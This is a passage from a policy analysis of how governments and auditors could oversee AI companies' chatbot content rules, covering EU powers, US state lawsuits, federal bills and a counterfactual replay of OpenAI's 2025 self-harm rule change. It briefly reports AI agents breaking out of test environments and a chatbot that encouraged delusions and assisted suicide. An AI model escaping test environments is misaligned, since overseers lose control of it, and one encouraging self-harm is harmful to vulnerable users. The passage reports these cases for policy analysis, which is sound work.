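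On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose AI models, block them from the market and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They enforce duties on documentation and severe risks, so a company could be fined for hiding its usage policy from officials but probably not for loosening it. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that broke out of test environments, not over what chatbots tell people.

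The EU's new ban on "nudification" apps is an exception because the law itself sets the content rule, so a company can't escape it by rewriting its policy. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban, which also covers AI-generated child abuse material, was in force.

US state attorneys general have taken the action closest to the cases in this reference. Eight sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the central allegation is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

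These suits target the difference between what a company told the public and what its product did, which is close to the definition of an enforcement gap. A state can demand internal records, and a settlement can require outside assessments for years, as the Federal Trade Commission's settlement with Facebook did. But suits are slow, and they give companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer promises about their chatbots, because those companies are harder to accuse of breaking a promise.

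*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares the three main proposals from members of Congress. None was law as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws, so California's rules on companion chatbots would remain in force. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which according to Rubio-Licht would make companies embed outside evaluators.

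| Law or proposal | What it does | Does it reach content rules? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Fines over documentation and severe risks | Indirectly, for example through harmful manipulation |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Bans apps that create fake nudes, and AI-generated child abuse material | Yes, on those subjects |
| Digital Services Act | Fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, including for applying published rules carelessly | Yes, for designated services such as ChatGPT's search |
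| Suits by state attorneys general | Challenge misleading claims about safety | Yes, where the chatbot's behaviour contradicts the claims |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Requires outside evaluators but sets no binding federal safety standards | Probably only if evaluators choose to look |
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Possibly at release, but not when a company later edits a rule |
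| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies; makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | In few cases |

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would suit content cases poorly. A teenager harmed by a chatbot is its user, not a third party. The women in Grok's pictures were third parties, but users had asked for those pictures, so a court might not call the result unintended.

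### What the design would cost

A month's notice and a suspension would delay some needed changes. If clinicians persuaded a company to let its chatbot talk more openly about suicide, the worse rule could stay in place for two months. The emergency exception partly addresses this problem, and the overseer could decline to suspend changes supported by good evidence. The remaining delay seems acceptable on subjects like self-harm, but not for the hundreds of small edits that companies make to their instructions.

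Political pressure is a more serious danger. The founding member writes that officials have "drifted into censorship" in the name of fighting disinformation or protecting children, and cites Gabon's suspension of Facebook and TikTok. A regulator that can block a model could use that power to demand friendlier answers about the government. The Federation of American Scientists' memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of American federal agencies, which makes its own proposal for a federal clearinghouse riskier.

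Government could regulate only procedure and let the company decide what its rules say. Officials would check whether the company announced its changes, followed its published rules, answered findings and passed the second test. Requiring these announcements would also help protect against government pressure, because a company that changed an answer under such pressure would have to publish the change and give a reason, though it could still lie about the reason.

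A private overseer could judge the substance of the rules, but people may then question its right to do so. A Lawfare podcast with Yoshino covers what makes a privately created board legitimate when its decisions have worldwide consequences. A diverse membership and an outside standard such as human rights law are partial answers, but neither gives users a vote.

Small companies could not afford a board or a yearly audit, but they could provide dated copies of their rules, a changelog and a contact for reports at almost no cost. The heavier duties could begin above a certain number of users, as they do under the Digital Services Act at 45 million a month. But a small company can cause great harm with an app for lonely teenagers or one that undresses people in photographs, so the threshold should also depend on the kind of product. Shared testing tools would reduce the cost for everyone.

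Oversight can also make people trust a product more than they should. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Something similar happened when Facebook's privacy assessors passed the company after the Cambridge Analytica leak. Nguyen and colleagues want any new standards body to state plainly that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence. An auditor of content rules should state what it tested, when, how many times and how large a problem it could have missed.

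### Replaying February 2025

OpenAI's self-harm rule is a useful test case for this design, though what follows is conjecture. In February 2025, the company moved the rule under a new heading and kept the ban on encouraging self-harm. Suppose it had published the text on 12 February as a draft that would take effect on 14 March, with a reason for each change. It would have had to explain the new heading, which its general statement about the update did not do. Clinicians might have objected to the example that marked "I am not a therapist" as a violation, since a group of them later recommended a rather similar reply.

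A clearinghouse could have assigned an auditor to run 300 long conversations about self-harm with the February version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o later scored 73.5 percent on OpenAI's own test of this kind. If the February version was equally weak, the auditor would have seen about 80 failures, far too many to be due to chance. The main finding would then have been that the model broke a ban present in both the old and the new text, rather than anything about the new heading.

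Suspending the change would have achieved little because the existing situation was already dangerous. The previous text, from May 2024, also told the model not to quit the conversation, and the model would have been just as unreliable. The overseer would also have needed the power to order a temporary safeguard, such as a crisis message that appears in long conversations about suicide, and few of the proposals spell out that power.

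If the auditor had reported on 26 February, OpenAI's answer would have been due on 28 March. After the Raine family sued in August, the company took about two months to report better results on difficult self-harm conversations. At the same speed, a fix begun on 28 March would have arrived in late May, and the second test would have come after that. Adam Raine died on 11 April, so on these assumptions the ordinary deadlines would have been too slow for him, though perhaps not for later users. Under an urgent deadline of one week, OpenAI would have had to answer by 5 March and might have added a temporary safeguard soon after, but nobody can know whether that would have changed his conversations.

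The auditor's right to publish would probably have mattered more than any fine. If the auditor had used it, parents and journalists could have read in March 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations, which OpenAI did not acknowledge until August. The EU could not yet fine AI companies over their general-purpose models, and the eight states did not sue until 20 months after the rule changed.
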